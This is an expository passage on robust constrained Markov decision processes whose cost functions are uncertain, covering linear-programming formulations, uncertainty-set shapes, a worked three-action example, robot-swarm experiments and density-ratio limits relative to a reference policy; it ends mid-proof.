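# Robust constrained Markov decision processes with an uncertain cost function

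## Budgets on cost and what it means not to know the cost

A constrained Markov decision process models an agent that makes a sequence of choices, earns reward for them, and must keep some running cost within a budget. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) gives the example of a factory owner who decides at regular intervals whether to repair a machine. Each decision has a working cost and an opportunity cost, and the owner wants to minimize the working cost while keeping the opportunity cost under a ceiling. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) had in mind computer and communication networks, where an operator might set an absolute limit on how often the system crashes.

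In the textbook version, the designer knows the cost of every action in every situation. In the robust version, the designer knows only a set of cost functions that contains the true one, and the policy must stay within budget under every function in the set.

### The model and its linear program

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic stationary policy always picks the same action in a given state.

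The process runs forever, so a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, which puts cumulative reward and cumulative cost on the same scale as the reward and cost of a single step.

With that scaling, the occupancy measure of a policy is

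$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shares sum to one. (Conventions differ. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, study robot deployments that eventually end, so they need no discounting, and their $\rho$ counts expected visits and can exceed one.) Expected reward is then $\sum\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and for a cost function $c$ the expected cost is $\sum\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $\rho$, and most of the theory rests on this fact.

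A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds such a cost function and a budget $D$. Finding the best policy becomes a linear program with $\rho$ as the unknown:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le D,\\
& \sum_{a}\rho(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')\quad\text{for every } s'.
\end{aligned}
$$

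Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state. The last line is a conservation law, which says that the time spent in a state must equal the time that starts there plus the discounted time that arrives through transitions. It rules out any $\rho$ that no policy could produce. The designer recovers a policy from an optimal $\rho$ by setting each action's probability in a state to its share of the time spent there. In states the agent never visits, any action will do. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the reissue of a standard monograph from 1999, develops the discounted theory this way.

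Ordinary MDPs rarely need the linear program, because dynamic programming can solve them state by state. It can do so because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent arrived there. This no longer works under a budget, since cost that the agent incurs in one state leaves less of the budget for others, and the best policy can depend on where the process is likely to start, as Chow and colleagues point out.

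### Three actions, and a reason to randomise

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. There is one state, with three actions and a budget of 0.5.

| Action | Reward | Nominal cost | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The nominal cost is the designer's best single estimate of the cost. The reference policy represents behaviour whose results have been acceptable so far, such as the recorded actions of people in the same position. Its average reward is 1.13 and its nominal cost is 0.211. The linear program doesn't use the reference policy, but the policy becomes useful once the cost column is uncertain.

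With one state, the conservation law requires only that the entries of $\rho$ sum to one, so the normalised occupancy measure is the three action probabilities. If the nominal cost is true, the solution is to always play C, which costs 0.4, within budget, and earns 5.

If the budget is tightened to 0.35, always playing C is no longer allowed, and the best deterministic choice is B, with a reward of 2. An agent that plays A a quarter of the time and C the rest has an expected cost of exactly 0.35 and an expected reward of 4, twice the reward of B. In an unconstrained MDP, randomizing could not beat every deterministic policy, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

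An optimal policy needs little randomising. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, and a corner has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints (leaving aside $\rho\ge 0$). Here the conservation law gives one constraint per state, and the budget adds one more. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action, so a single budget leaves room for one extra action in the whole policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that, with countably many states and $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. For long-run average reward and one constraint, Beutler and Ross had already found that the optimal policy is either deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies by a biased coin toss at each step.

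That coin toss also shows that the budget limits the expected cost, not the cost of each step. In the mixed policy, three steps in four cost 0.4, which is over the limit of 0.35. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same criticism of using CMDPs to limit what an AI agent spends on each request, because a bound on expected cost does not directly express whether any single request complies.

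### The price of a budget

Beutler and Ross reached their result by replacing the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda c$, where $\lambda\ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier that penalizes cost, and dropping the constraint. For each $\lambda$, this gives an ordinary MDP that dynamic programming can solve. The cost of the optimal policy falls or stays the same as $\lambda$ increases, so one looks for the smallest $\lambda$ at which the policy fits the budget.

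In the example with budget 0.35, the Lagrange multiplier is 20, which gives A, B and C penalized rewards of −3, −4 and −3. With a multiplier below 20, the agent always plays C and exceeds the budget, and with one above 20, it always plays A and leaves some of the budget unused. At 20, A and C tie, and the budget determines the probability of playing each. B is not the best choice for any multiplier. The optimum with the right multiplier equals the optimum with the hard constraint, which is what strong duality means.

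The multiplier also measures how much the budget matters. In the example, raising the budget from 0.35 to 0.36 raises the best achievable reward from 4 to 4.2, which is twenty times the increase in the budget. *CLAUSE* (2025), which applies a CMDP to search in knowledge graphs, states that under standard regularity conditions the optimal multiplier is the derivative of the optimal value with respect to the budget. Economists call this a shadow price. Its value depends on the current budget, and in the example it drops to zero once the budget passes 0.4, because no mixture of the three actions can cost more than that. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) notes that in any CMDP, if even the highest-cost policy stays within budget, the multiplier is zero and the problem is an MDP without constraints.

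At the original budget of 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint is therefore zero. The constraint does not affect the solution, which puts all its weight on C based on one estimated number.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Delage and Mannor observe in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* that designers typically estimate the parameters of these models from data, learn them from experience, or set them by hand, so it is unsurprising when a strategy performs differently than its designer expected. The parameters can be wrong in different ways, each of which leads to different mathematics.

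Not knowing the cost can mean that the true cost function is the same at every step, but the designer does not know which function it is. The error then does not average out over more steps, because a transition that costs more than estimated does so every time. Chow and colleagues treat their robots' travel times this way because it is often hard to give a probability distribution for the error but possible to bound its size. They also warn against confusing this uncertainty with the randomness in the outcome of an action. An agent can know every transition probability exactly without knowing what each transition costs.

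The designer may have **a probability distribution over the possible cost functions**. If the budget only has to hold on average over them, the designer can put the mean cost into the linear program and solve it as before, because expected cost is linear in $c$. Limiting the probability of an overrun is a different problem. Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion addresses it for MDPs. The counterpart for CMDPs is the chance constraint, which requires the budget to hold with at least a stated probability.

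A variation on the invented example shows the difference between these two cases. Suppose A and B have the costs in the table, while C costs either 0.4 or 1.3. With no probabilities attached, the policy must stay within the budget of 0.5 even if C costs 1.3. The best policy then plays B four times in five and C once in five, and earns 2.6. Now suppose the higher cost has a probability of 4%. The mean cost of C is then 0.436, so always playing C meets the budget on average and earns 5. It also meets a chance constraint at 95%, but not at 99%, where the best policy again earns 2.6. The possible costs are the same throughout, but the best reward varies between 2.6 and 5 depending on what the designer is willing to claim about their likelihood.

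**Unknown transition probabilities.** The factory owner may know what a breakdown costs and not know how fast the machine wears out. This case is harder in kind. When only the cost is unknown, a policy has one occupancy measure, and the designer can hold it up against every candidate cost. When the transitions are unknown, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under each candidate model. Varagapriya writes the expected cost of a stationary policy $\pi$ as

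$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu^{\top}(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}c_\pi,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $c_\pi$ are the transition matrix and the cost vector under that policy. The cost enters this expression linearly. The transition probabilities sit inside a matrix inverse. Her survey of the literature fits the formula: work on uncertain CMDPs has mostly dealt with costs, and little of it with transitions.

The name "robust CMDP" is used for two kinds of uncertainty, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. The uncertainty set contains costs in Chow and colleagues' work, but transition models in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), where a robust CMDP becomes an ordinary CMDP if the set has a single member.

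### The robust constraint

For a fixed but unknown cost in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the requirement is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ D.$$

The maximum is taken outside the sum, so a single cost function applies to the whole policy, but which member of the set is worst can change from one policy to the next. The objective is still the ordinary expected reward, and the conservation law stays the same because the transitions are known.

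A robust constraint differs from the more familiar form of robustness in MDPs, which maximises worst-case reward. There the unknown quantity is part of the objective, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in its least favourable case. Every policy is permitted, and an answer always exists. A robust constraint limits which policies are permitted, and the agent chooses the permitted policy with the highest ordinary reward. If the set of possible cost functions is wide enough, there may be no permitted policy.

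Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, treated return and cost separately when they trained simulated robots to handle physics that could differ from training. One of their objectives maximises expected return under a worst-case constraint. Another uses the worst case for both return and cost, which may occur under different physics. They recommend the first when disturbances are expected to affect the constraint much more than the return. An uncertain cost function with a known reward is the extreme of that situation, because the reward has no worst case.

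Subtracting the cost from the reward at a weight chosen beforehand, then maximising the worst case of the total, does not guarantee that the agent stays within budget. Take the variation in which C may cost 1.3. At a weight of 2 per unit of cost, the worst-case totals for A, B and C are 0.6, 1.4 and 2.4, so the agent always plays C, and its cost may be more than double the budget. At a weight of 4, the agent always plays B and earns 2, less than the 2.6 that the budget allows. B and C tie only at a weight of 3, and even then the weight does not determine how often to play each. The designer has to compute the weight from the budget and the uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues' algorithms therefore adjust this weight, the multiplier, during training, raising it when the estimated worst-case cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

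### Wrong numbers and missing entries

All of this takes the set $\mathcal{U}$ as given, but a designer may want it to cover two different things. The first is error in a specified cost. Chow and colleagues write the true cost as the nominal cost plus an error term, with an upper bound on the error for each state and action. Their cost is travel time and their budget is a deadline. Everyone agrees that travel time should be limited, but its size is uncertain. Trial runs could supply the error bounds.

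The second is a harm that nobody wrote into the cost function. Suppose one of those robots arrives on time but blocks a fire exit on the way. An error in the travel time can't represent that harm. Mathematically, the formula still applies, because any true cost function equals the nominal one plus some difference, whatever that difference consists of. But the designer has to set a limit on the difference and has no trial runs to estimate it from. If the limits are percentages of the nominal cost, an entry of zero gets no allowance for error. If they come from a list of suspected errors, they protect only against the errors on that list.

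Widening the uncertainty set equally for every action is not enough either. If any action in the three-action example could carry an unlisted harm of up to 0.4, the worst-case cost of A, the mildest of the three, is 0.6. This exceeds the budget of 0.5, so no action is allowed. Yet the reference policy takes A nine times in ten, with results that people have accepted, and takes C once in a hundred. That record is evidence about harms missing from the cost column, and a uniform allowance ignores it.

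## Budgets that hold for every cost in a set

A robust constraint often covers infinitely many cost functions, but a linear-programming solver can handle only finitely many constraints. This is a minor problem when the transition probabilities are known, because each policy then has a single occupancy measure and the designer can often write its worst-case cost in closed form.

### The worst case as a formula

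Write every candidate cost as $c=\bar c+\varepsilon$, where $\bar c$ is the nominal cost and the error $\varepsilon$ belongs to an error set $\mathcal{E}$. The nominal part is the same for every candidate, so it comes out of the maximum:

$$\max_{\varepsilon\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\big(\bar c(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)\big)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\bar c(s,a)+h_{\mathcal{E}}(\rho),\qquad h_{\mathcal{E}}(\rho)=\max_{\varepsilon\in\mathcal{E}}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a).$$

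The function $h_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the support function of the error set. It gives the largest expected error that any member of the set produces under $\rho$. Chow and colleagues separate the two parts in the same way for their robots. They also check that some error in the set attains the maximum, which holds because their set is closed and bounded and the expected error is linear in $\varepsilon$.

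For a fixed error, the expected error is linear in $\rho$. The maximum of a family of linear functions is convex, so $h_{\mathcal{E}}$ is convex whatever the shape of $\mathcal{E}$. If two occupancy measures meet the robust budget, every mixture of them does too. The mixture can have a lower worst-case cost than the weighted average of their worst-case costs, since the error that is worst for one need not be worst for the other. Because the budget constraint is convex and the reward and conservation law are linear, a policy that no small change can improve is the best policy overall.

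Doubling every error in $\mathcal{E}$ doubles $h_{\mathcal{E}}$. Adding all the weighted averages of errors already in the set leaves $h_{\mathcal{E}}$ unchanged, because an average can never exceed the largest of the values averaged. A designer who suspects two cost functions can therefore include just those two and also be protected against every weighted average of them.

The worst-case cost depends on the policy only through $\rho$, and a stationary policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy. Chow and colleagues can therefore search only stationary randomised policies without missing a better one. This assumes that the agent does not react to the costs it observes. In their model, the state includes the robot's location but not the elapsed time, so the robot can't hurry through one corridor because the previous one was unexpectedly slow. A policy that reacted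 to observed costs would have a different occupancy measure under each candidate cost, and the formula above would no longer apply.

### A game against the cost

In the three-action example, actions A, B and C have nominal costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose that exactly one action costs 0.4 more than its nominal cost, and the designer does not know which. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case cost of 0.6 with A, 0.7 with B or 0.8 with C, all over budget. If the agent instead takes each action a third of the time, it incurs the extra cost a third of the time, whichever action carries it. Its worst-case expected cost is then $0.3+0.4/3$, or about 0.433, which is within the budget.

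No policy has a worst case below 0.433. Adding an average of the three candidates to the set doesn't change any policy's worst case, so the designer may add the average with an error of 0.233 on A, 0.133 on B and 0.033 on C. Under that error, every action costs 0.433, and so does every mixture of actions.

This is a zero-sum game. The agent chooses $\rho$ to make the expected cost small, an imagined opponent chooses the cost function to make it large, and the expected cost is linear in each choice. If both choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the game a value:

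$$\min_{\rho}\max_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\max_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\min_{\rho}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The discounted occupancy measures form a convex set, and so do the cost functions once the designer adds all their weighted averages. The minimax value over these two sets is the smallest budget that some policy can meet under every cost function. If the budget is smaller than that, a single cost function in the enlarged set proves the problem infeasible, because every policy exceeds the budget under it.

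The reward problem has a matching property. Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ is closed, bounded and convex, and some policy keeps its worst-case cost strictly below $D$. Then

$$\max_{\rho\,:\,\max_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\sum\rho c\,\le D}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;=\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\ \max_{\rho\,:\,\sum\rho c\,\le D}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The left side is the best reward under the robust constraint, and the right side is the best reward in an ordinary CMDP whose single cost function is the least favourable member of the set. The proof that they are equal adds the robust constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$. For each $\lambda$, the penalised reward is linear in $\rho$ and linear in $c$, so the minimax theorem allows the maximum over $\rho$ and the minimum over $c$ to be swapped, which leaves the Lagrangian of an ordinary CMDP. Strong duality therefore holds when only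 the cost is uncertain, but it can fail when the transitions are uncertain as well.

When an extra cost of 0.4 falls on one unknown action, the best robust policy takes A with probability 1/7 and B and C with probability 3/7 each. It earns 22/7, or about 3.14. The least favourable cost puts 90% of the extra 0.4 on C and 10% on B, so A, B and C cost 0.2, 0.34 and 0.76. Even a designer who knew that these were the true costs could earn at most 22/7.

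Knowing the least favourable cost is not enough to find the robust policy. Under that cost, the agent can earn the same 3.14 by mixing only A and C, choosing C about 54% of the time. But if the whole extra 0.4 falls on C, that mixture costs 0.52 and exceeds the budget. The robust policy avoids this by using all three actions, one more than an optimal policy needs when a single known cost has a budget. It needs the third because two of the candidate costs, one with the extra on B and one with the extra on C, reach the limit at the same time.

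### Shapes of the error set

How hard the problem is to solve depends on the shape of the set. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025), a paper on general robust optimisation, lists boxes, budgeted sets and ellipsoids among the common choices. A box gives each entry its own interval, and a budgeted set is a polytope that also limits the total error. In the table below, $\bar\varepsilon$ holds the upper limits of the intervals, and the designer supplies $F$, $g$, $P$ and $\kappa$.

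| Error set | Worst-case excess over the nominal cost | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent intervals | $\sum\rho\,\bar\varepsilon$ | Linear program |
| Polytope, $F\varepsilon\le g$ | $\min\{g^\top y : F^\top y=\rho,\ y\ge0\}$ | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid, $\varepsilon=Pu$ with $\lVert u\rVert_2\le\kappa$ | $\kappa\,\lVert P^\top\rho\rVert_2$ | Second-order cone program |
| Set defined by a linear matrix inequality | Optimal value of a dual problem over matrices | Semidefinite program |

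When each cost has its own interval, the worst error puts every entry at its upper limit, because occupancy measures are never negative. The designer therefore replaces $\bar c$ with $\bar c+\bar\varepsilon$ and solves an ordinary CMDP. If each cost in the example may be up to 50% above its nominal value, the three costs become 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The best policy then plays A a third of the time and C two-thirds, and earns 3.67, compared with 5 in the nominal problem. The worst case is the same if the errors may change from one step to the next, since the upper limit is the worst value at every step. For sets of other shapes, letting the errors change can raise the worst case, because each step may then have its own worst error.

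**Polytopes.** When flat faces bound the set, its worst member is always at a corner. The designer can therefore write one ordinary budget constraint for each corner, which gives a CMDP with several costs. Alternatively, the designer can describe the set by its faces and use linear-programming duality. The dual variables $y$ assign a weight to each face, and any weights that satisfy $F^\top y=\rho$ and $y\ge0$ give an upper bound $g^\top y$ on the expected error. The designer adds $y$ to the unknowns and requires $\sum\rho\bar c+g^\top y\le D$. The program doesn't need to include the minimum over $y$, because any $y$ that satisfies these constraints is enough.

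**Ellipsoids.** An ellipsoid has no corners, so it excludes the case in which every entry is at its limit at once. The excess is then a norm of $\rho$ weighted by the matrix $P$, which can also link the errors in different entries. If a single unknown factor drives all the errors, $P$ has one column. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) showed in *Robust Convex Optimization* that with ellipsoidal sets the robust versions of several standard convex problems, including linear programs, are exactly or approximately tractable. In the example, using the ellipsoid that fits inside the intervals and touches each of their limits raises the best reward from 3.67 to 3.98. The designer chooses the radius $\kappa$, or can derive it from a stated probability of staying within budget if the costs are Gaussian.

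Semidefinite uncertainty sets suit costs that depend on an uncertain matrix. Suppose a vehicle's cost is $x^\top Qx$, where the vector $x$ contains its sideways offset and heading error, and the designer knows only that $Q$ is positive semidefinite with trace at most $\tau$. Let $M_\rho=\sum\rho(s,a)\,x(s,a)\,x(s,a)^\top$ be the average of $xx^\top$ under the policy's occupancy measure $\rho$. The worst-case cost is $\tau$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M_\rho$, so a budget $D$ limits the vehicle's deviations in whichever direction they are largest. A solver can impose this budget as the matrix inequality $D\,I-\tau M_\rho\succeq 0$.

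Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2022) applied these tools to CMDPs in *Constrained Markov decision processes with uncertain costs*. In her thesis, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes Under Uncertain Running Costs and Transition Probabilities*, Varagapriya (2024) proves that the robust problem with known transitions is equivalent to a linear program for polytopic sets, a second-order cone program for ellipsoidal sets and a semidefinite program for sets built on the semidefinite cone. The computed answer therefore differs from the robust problem's exact solution only by the solver's numerical tolerance.

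She tests a variant of the factory owner's repair problem, known as machine replacement. She computes optimal policies for it and measures solution times on randomly generated instances of different sizes. Such experiments can show how policies respond to uncertain costs and how large a problem the solver can handle. They provide little evidence about whether a set is wide enough in practice, because whoever generates the instance also specifies the set.

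With uncertain transitions, *Rank-1 transition uncertainties in constrained Markov decision processes* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2024) considers only stationary policies and a simple structure for the errors, but still arrives at a bilinear program, in which unknowns are multiplied together. Varagapriya's later work on transitions also ends in bilinear constraints. Such problems can have local optima that are not global, which convexity rules out when only the cost is uncertain.

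### Adding one cost at a time

Some sets have too many corners to list and no convenient description by faces or norms. In *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Zhang, Peng and colleagues study a family of costs $c_y$ in which the parameter $y$ ranges over a continuous set. One of their examples is an underwater drone whose energy use depends on salinity, temperature and currents that are not known beforehand. Another is a hand-written cost function that may be wrong. Each $y$ can also have its own budget, instead of the single $D$ used so far.

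Their method starts with one cost function, solves the linear program for it, and searches for the cost that the resulting policy violates most. It adds that cost to the list and solves again, and it stops when the search finds no violation. In the three-action example with an extra 0.4 in an unknown place, two rounds of additions are enough:

1. With only the nominal cost, the agent always plays C and earns 5. The worst case is an extra 0.4 on C, which brings the cost to 0.8.
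2. With that cost on the list, the agent plays B 60% of the time and C 40%, and earns 3.2. The worst case is now an extra 0.4 on B, and the cost is 0.58.
3. With both on the list, the agent plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and earns 3.14. An extra 0.4 on A gives a cost of only 0.39, so the search ends.

Until the last round, the current policy may be unsafe. Its reward is an upper bound on the reward of any robust policy, because it is subject to fewer constraints.

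Zhang and colleagues bound the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy, provided that the cost varies smoothly with $y$ and the search for the worst cost is exact. The dimension of $y$ appears in that bound as an exponent, so the guarantee is useful mainly for costs with few unknown parameters. The search may also be hard. The constraint is convex in $\rho$ for any family of costs, but finding the worst $y$ can be a non-convex problem if the cost depends on $y$ in a complicated way. An alternative is to lay a grid over the parameter set and write one constraint per grid point, but the method of adding costs did much better in their example on discharging sewage.

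They also consider an agent that has to estimate the transition probabilities from recorded data. The amount of data they require doesn't depend on the set of costs, because the cost functions are given and only the transitions have to be estimated.

### A limit on the total error

Chow and colleagues found intervals too cautious for their robots, since it is unlikely that every travel time will be at its worst at once. They let each travel time exceed its nominal value by up to $\bar\varepsilon(s,a)$ and added a cap $\Gamma$, an error budget, on the sum of the excesses over all state-action pairs:

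$$\mathcal{E}=\Big\{\varepsilon:\ 0\le\varepsilon(s,a)\le\bar\varepsilon(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,\quad \sum_{s,a}\varepsilon(s,a)\le\Gamma\Big\}.$$

At $\Gamma=0$ the designer trusts the nominal cost. When $\Gamma$ equals the sum of all the upper limits, the cap has no effect and the set is a box.

The set is a polytope, so the designer could write one budget constraint per corner. With $n$ state-action pairs, however, there can be on the order of $2^n$ corners. Chow and colleagues avoid the list by taking the dual of the opponent's problem. For a fixed $\rho$ the opponent solves a linear program, and strong duality gives

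$$h_{\mathcal{E}}(\rho)=\min_{\theta\ge0,\ \eta\ge0}\Big\{\Gamma\theta+\sum_{s,a}\bar\varepsilon(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)\ :\ \theta+\eta(s,a)\ge\rho(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a\Big\}.$$

The opponent's best play explains the variables. Error does the most damage on the pairs the agent uses most, so the opponent raises the most-used pair to its limit, then the next, until $\Gamma$ runs out. The price $\theta$ is the occupancy of the pair at which that happens, and $\eta(s,a)$ is the amount by which a pair's occupancy exceeds $\theta$. Any other choice of $\theta$ and $\eta$ that satisfies the inequalities overestimates the worst case, so it can never make an unsafe policy look safe. The robust constraint therefore becomes

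$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\bar c(s,a)+\Gamma\theta+\sum_{s,a}\bar\varepsilon(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)\le D,\qquad \theta+\eta(s,a)\ge\rho(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,$$

with $\theta$ and $\eta$ as extra unknowns. The linear program has $2n+1$ variables, and its number of constraints grows in proportion to $n$, whatever the value of $\Gamma$. For 100 state-action pairs that means 201 variables, where a list of corners could run to $2^{100}$. Chow and colleagues go on to call the computational complexity linear in $n$. The derivation supports that for the size of the program, but solving a linear program generally takes more than linear time.

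### Robots with a deadline

The application is a swarm of cheap robots that must reach target locations in a building before a deadline. The map is a graph, and at each point a robot chooses the next point and an intended travel time from a grid of values set by the designer. Slower travel is safer, and a "safety function" gives the probability of surviving each leg at a given intended time. A robot that fails stops for good. The policy maximises the probability of arrival while keeping the expected duration within the deadline for every set of travel times allowed by $\mathcal{E}$. The model treats the safety function as known, so $\mathcal{E}$ covers errors in how long a leg takes but not in how dangerous it is.

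In all the experiments, a leg could take up to 50% longer than intended. The first tests used the full error budget, so every leg counted as 1.5 times its intended travel time. The computed success probabilities were 0.5356, 0.7321 and 0.9172 for deadlines of 175, 237 and 299. In 1,000 simulated runs per deadline, the robot's success rates were 0.5350, 0.7370 and 0.9140, and the mean durations were 115.3, 158.5 and 199.7, well within the deadlines.

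Those durations are almost exactly two-thirds of the deadlines, as one would expect if the simulated robots travelled at their intended times and the policy held the other third in reserve. If so, the runs confirm that the software computes the right probabilities, but they never expose a robot to the delays that the set allows, so the protection against those delays depends on the theorem.

Expected duration is also a flawed measure of punctuality, because robots that fail early have short trips, which lower the average. With a deadline of 175, successful trips took 200 on average. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the high failure rate and note that the discrepancy shrinks when success is likely. With a deadline of 237, successful trips took 199.8 on average. If every leg were 50% longer, successful trips would take about 300, while the expected duration over all trips, including failures,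 would still be about 237. The robust constraint would hold, but most of the robots that arrived would be late.

Each robot in the swarm is assigned a target and follows its own policy, with no communication after launch. A target is reached if at least one of its robots arrives. If each robot sent to target $j$ fails to reach it with probability $p_j$, and $n_j$ robots are sent there, the mission succeeds with probability $\prod_j(1-p_j^{\,n_j})$. Chow and colleagues give an assignment algorithm for large swarms that approaches the optimum as the number of robots grows. At a quarter of the full error budget and a deadline of 175, a success probability above 0.8 required at least 118 robots when targets were assigned at random and at least 69 when the assignment was optimised. The calculation assumes that robots fail independently and do not get in each other's way.

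### Why a small error budget does most of the damage

Chow and colleagues also varied $\Gamma$ for a single robot with the deadline fixed at 237. The table gives the computed success probabilities, and the simulated rates are within 0.006 of them.

| Error budget Γ, as a share of the full budget | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9853 |
| 0.5% | 0.8850 |
| 0.75% | 0.8390 |
| 1% | 0.8227 |
| 1.25% | 0.8166 |
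| 2.5% | 0.7464 |
| 25% | 0.7321 |
| 100% | 0.7321 |

Almost two-thirds of the total loss occurs by 1% of the full budget, and more than nine-tenths by 2.5%. Chow and colleagues note the steep fall and the levelling off but do not explain them.

A likely explanation is that a policy uses few of the available state-action pairs. The full budget adds up the possible delays on every leg of the map at every intended travel time, but a robot on its way to one target crosses only a fraction of the map and, apart from some randomising, chooses one travel time per leg. Errors on unused pairs don't affect the expected duration, so the opponent puts all of $\Gamma$ on the pairs the robot uses, and a small share of the full budget may be enough to push most of them to their limits. This is an interpretation, because Chow and colleagues do not report how many pairs their policies use.

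The same is true of the three-action example. If each error can be up to half the nominal cost, the upper limits on the errors are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which add up to a full error budget of 0.45.

- At $\Gamma=0.1$, the worst case for an agent that always plays C is exactly 0.5. The best reward is still 5.
- At $\Gamma=0.2$, the opponent can bring C to its limit of 0.6. The best reward falls to 4.0, which the agent can earn by playing C three-quarters of the time and A the rest.
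- With full intervals, the best reward is 3.67. It reaches that level at $\Gamma=0.375$ and falls no further.

Here the reward falls over most of the range, because the agent uses two or three of only three actions. Adding 97 useless actions, each with no reward, a nominal cost of 0.4 and an error limit of 0.2, does not change the best reward for each $\Gamma$. The agent never takes them, because action A is better than any of them even at its own worst cost. But the full error budget grows from 0.45 to 19.85. The reward is still 5 when $\Gamma$ is 0.5% of the full budget, drops to 4.0 at 1%, and reaches its minimum of 3.67 at 1.9%. The unused actions alone make the curve resemble the one for the robots.

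A percentage of the full error budget is a poor measure of how cautious a design is. If Chow and colleagues had made their grid of travel times twice as fine, the full budget would have roughly doubled, and 1% of it would have allowed about twice as much delay on the same route. The value of $\Gamma$ itself is easier to interpret because, for a robot that uses each leg at most once, it is an upper limit on the total delay of a trip.

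Even the absolute value depends on how the designer divides up the actions. Suppose the designer lists C ten times under different names, each with its own error of up to 0.2, and keeps $\Gamma$ at 0.2. An agent that spreads its choices evenly over the ten copies has a worst-case cost of 0.42, because the opponent can add a total error of only 0.2 across the copies. The constraint then allows the full reward of 5 instead of 4.0. But if the copies are really the same action, they all share the same error, and the true cost could be 0.6.

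The robots' grid carries the same risk. Two nearly equal travel times for one corridor count as separate pairs with separate errors, although a wet floor would slow the robot at both. Intervals avoid this risk because they allow every copy to reach its limit at once. A designer who wants to keep a cap on the total can add constraints that link related errors. The set remains a polytope and the problem a linear program, but the designer has to specify which errors are related.

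## Unspecified costs and limits relative to a reference policy

Intervals, ellipsoids and error budgets all require the designer to set error limits, but the designer can't set them for a harm that nobody has thought of. The designer can instead use the record of the reference policy. If an action were both common in that record and very harmful, somebody would probably have noticed the harm. The record is much weaker evidence about actions that people rarely take.

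To turn this into a set of costs, let $\rho_\sigma$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy $\sigma$, and take every non-negative cost function whose expectation under that policy is at most 1:

$$\mathcal{C}_\sigma=\Big\{c\ge 0:\ \sum_{s,a}\rho_\sigma(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le 1\Big\}.$$

The agent's expected cost must be at most $t$ for every $c$ in this set. The 1 only sets the unit of cost. If the reference policy's unlisted harm averages at most $k$, and the designer will tolerate at most $D$ from the agent, dividing all costs by $k$ gives the set above with $t=D/k$.

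The set allows higher costs for actions the reference policy rarely takes, and the designer doesn't have to list any harms. In the three-action example, the reference policy plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If all the cost falls on one action, that cost can be as high as 1.11 for A, 11.1 for B and 100 for C.

### The worst case is a density ratio

The density ratio $\rho(s,a)/\rho_\sigma(s,a)$ measures how many times more often a policy visits a state-action pair than the reference policy does. The robust constraint over $\mathcal{C}_\sigma$ holds exactly when no density ratio exceeds $t$, that is, when

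$$\rho(s,a)\le t\,\rho_\sigma(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s,a.$$

To prove this, suppose first that the inequality holds everywhere. Costs are non-negative, so multiplying both sides by $c(s,a)$ and adding up gives

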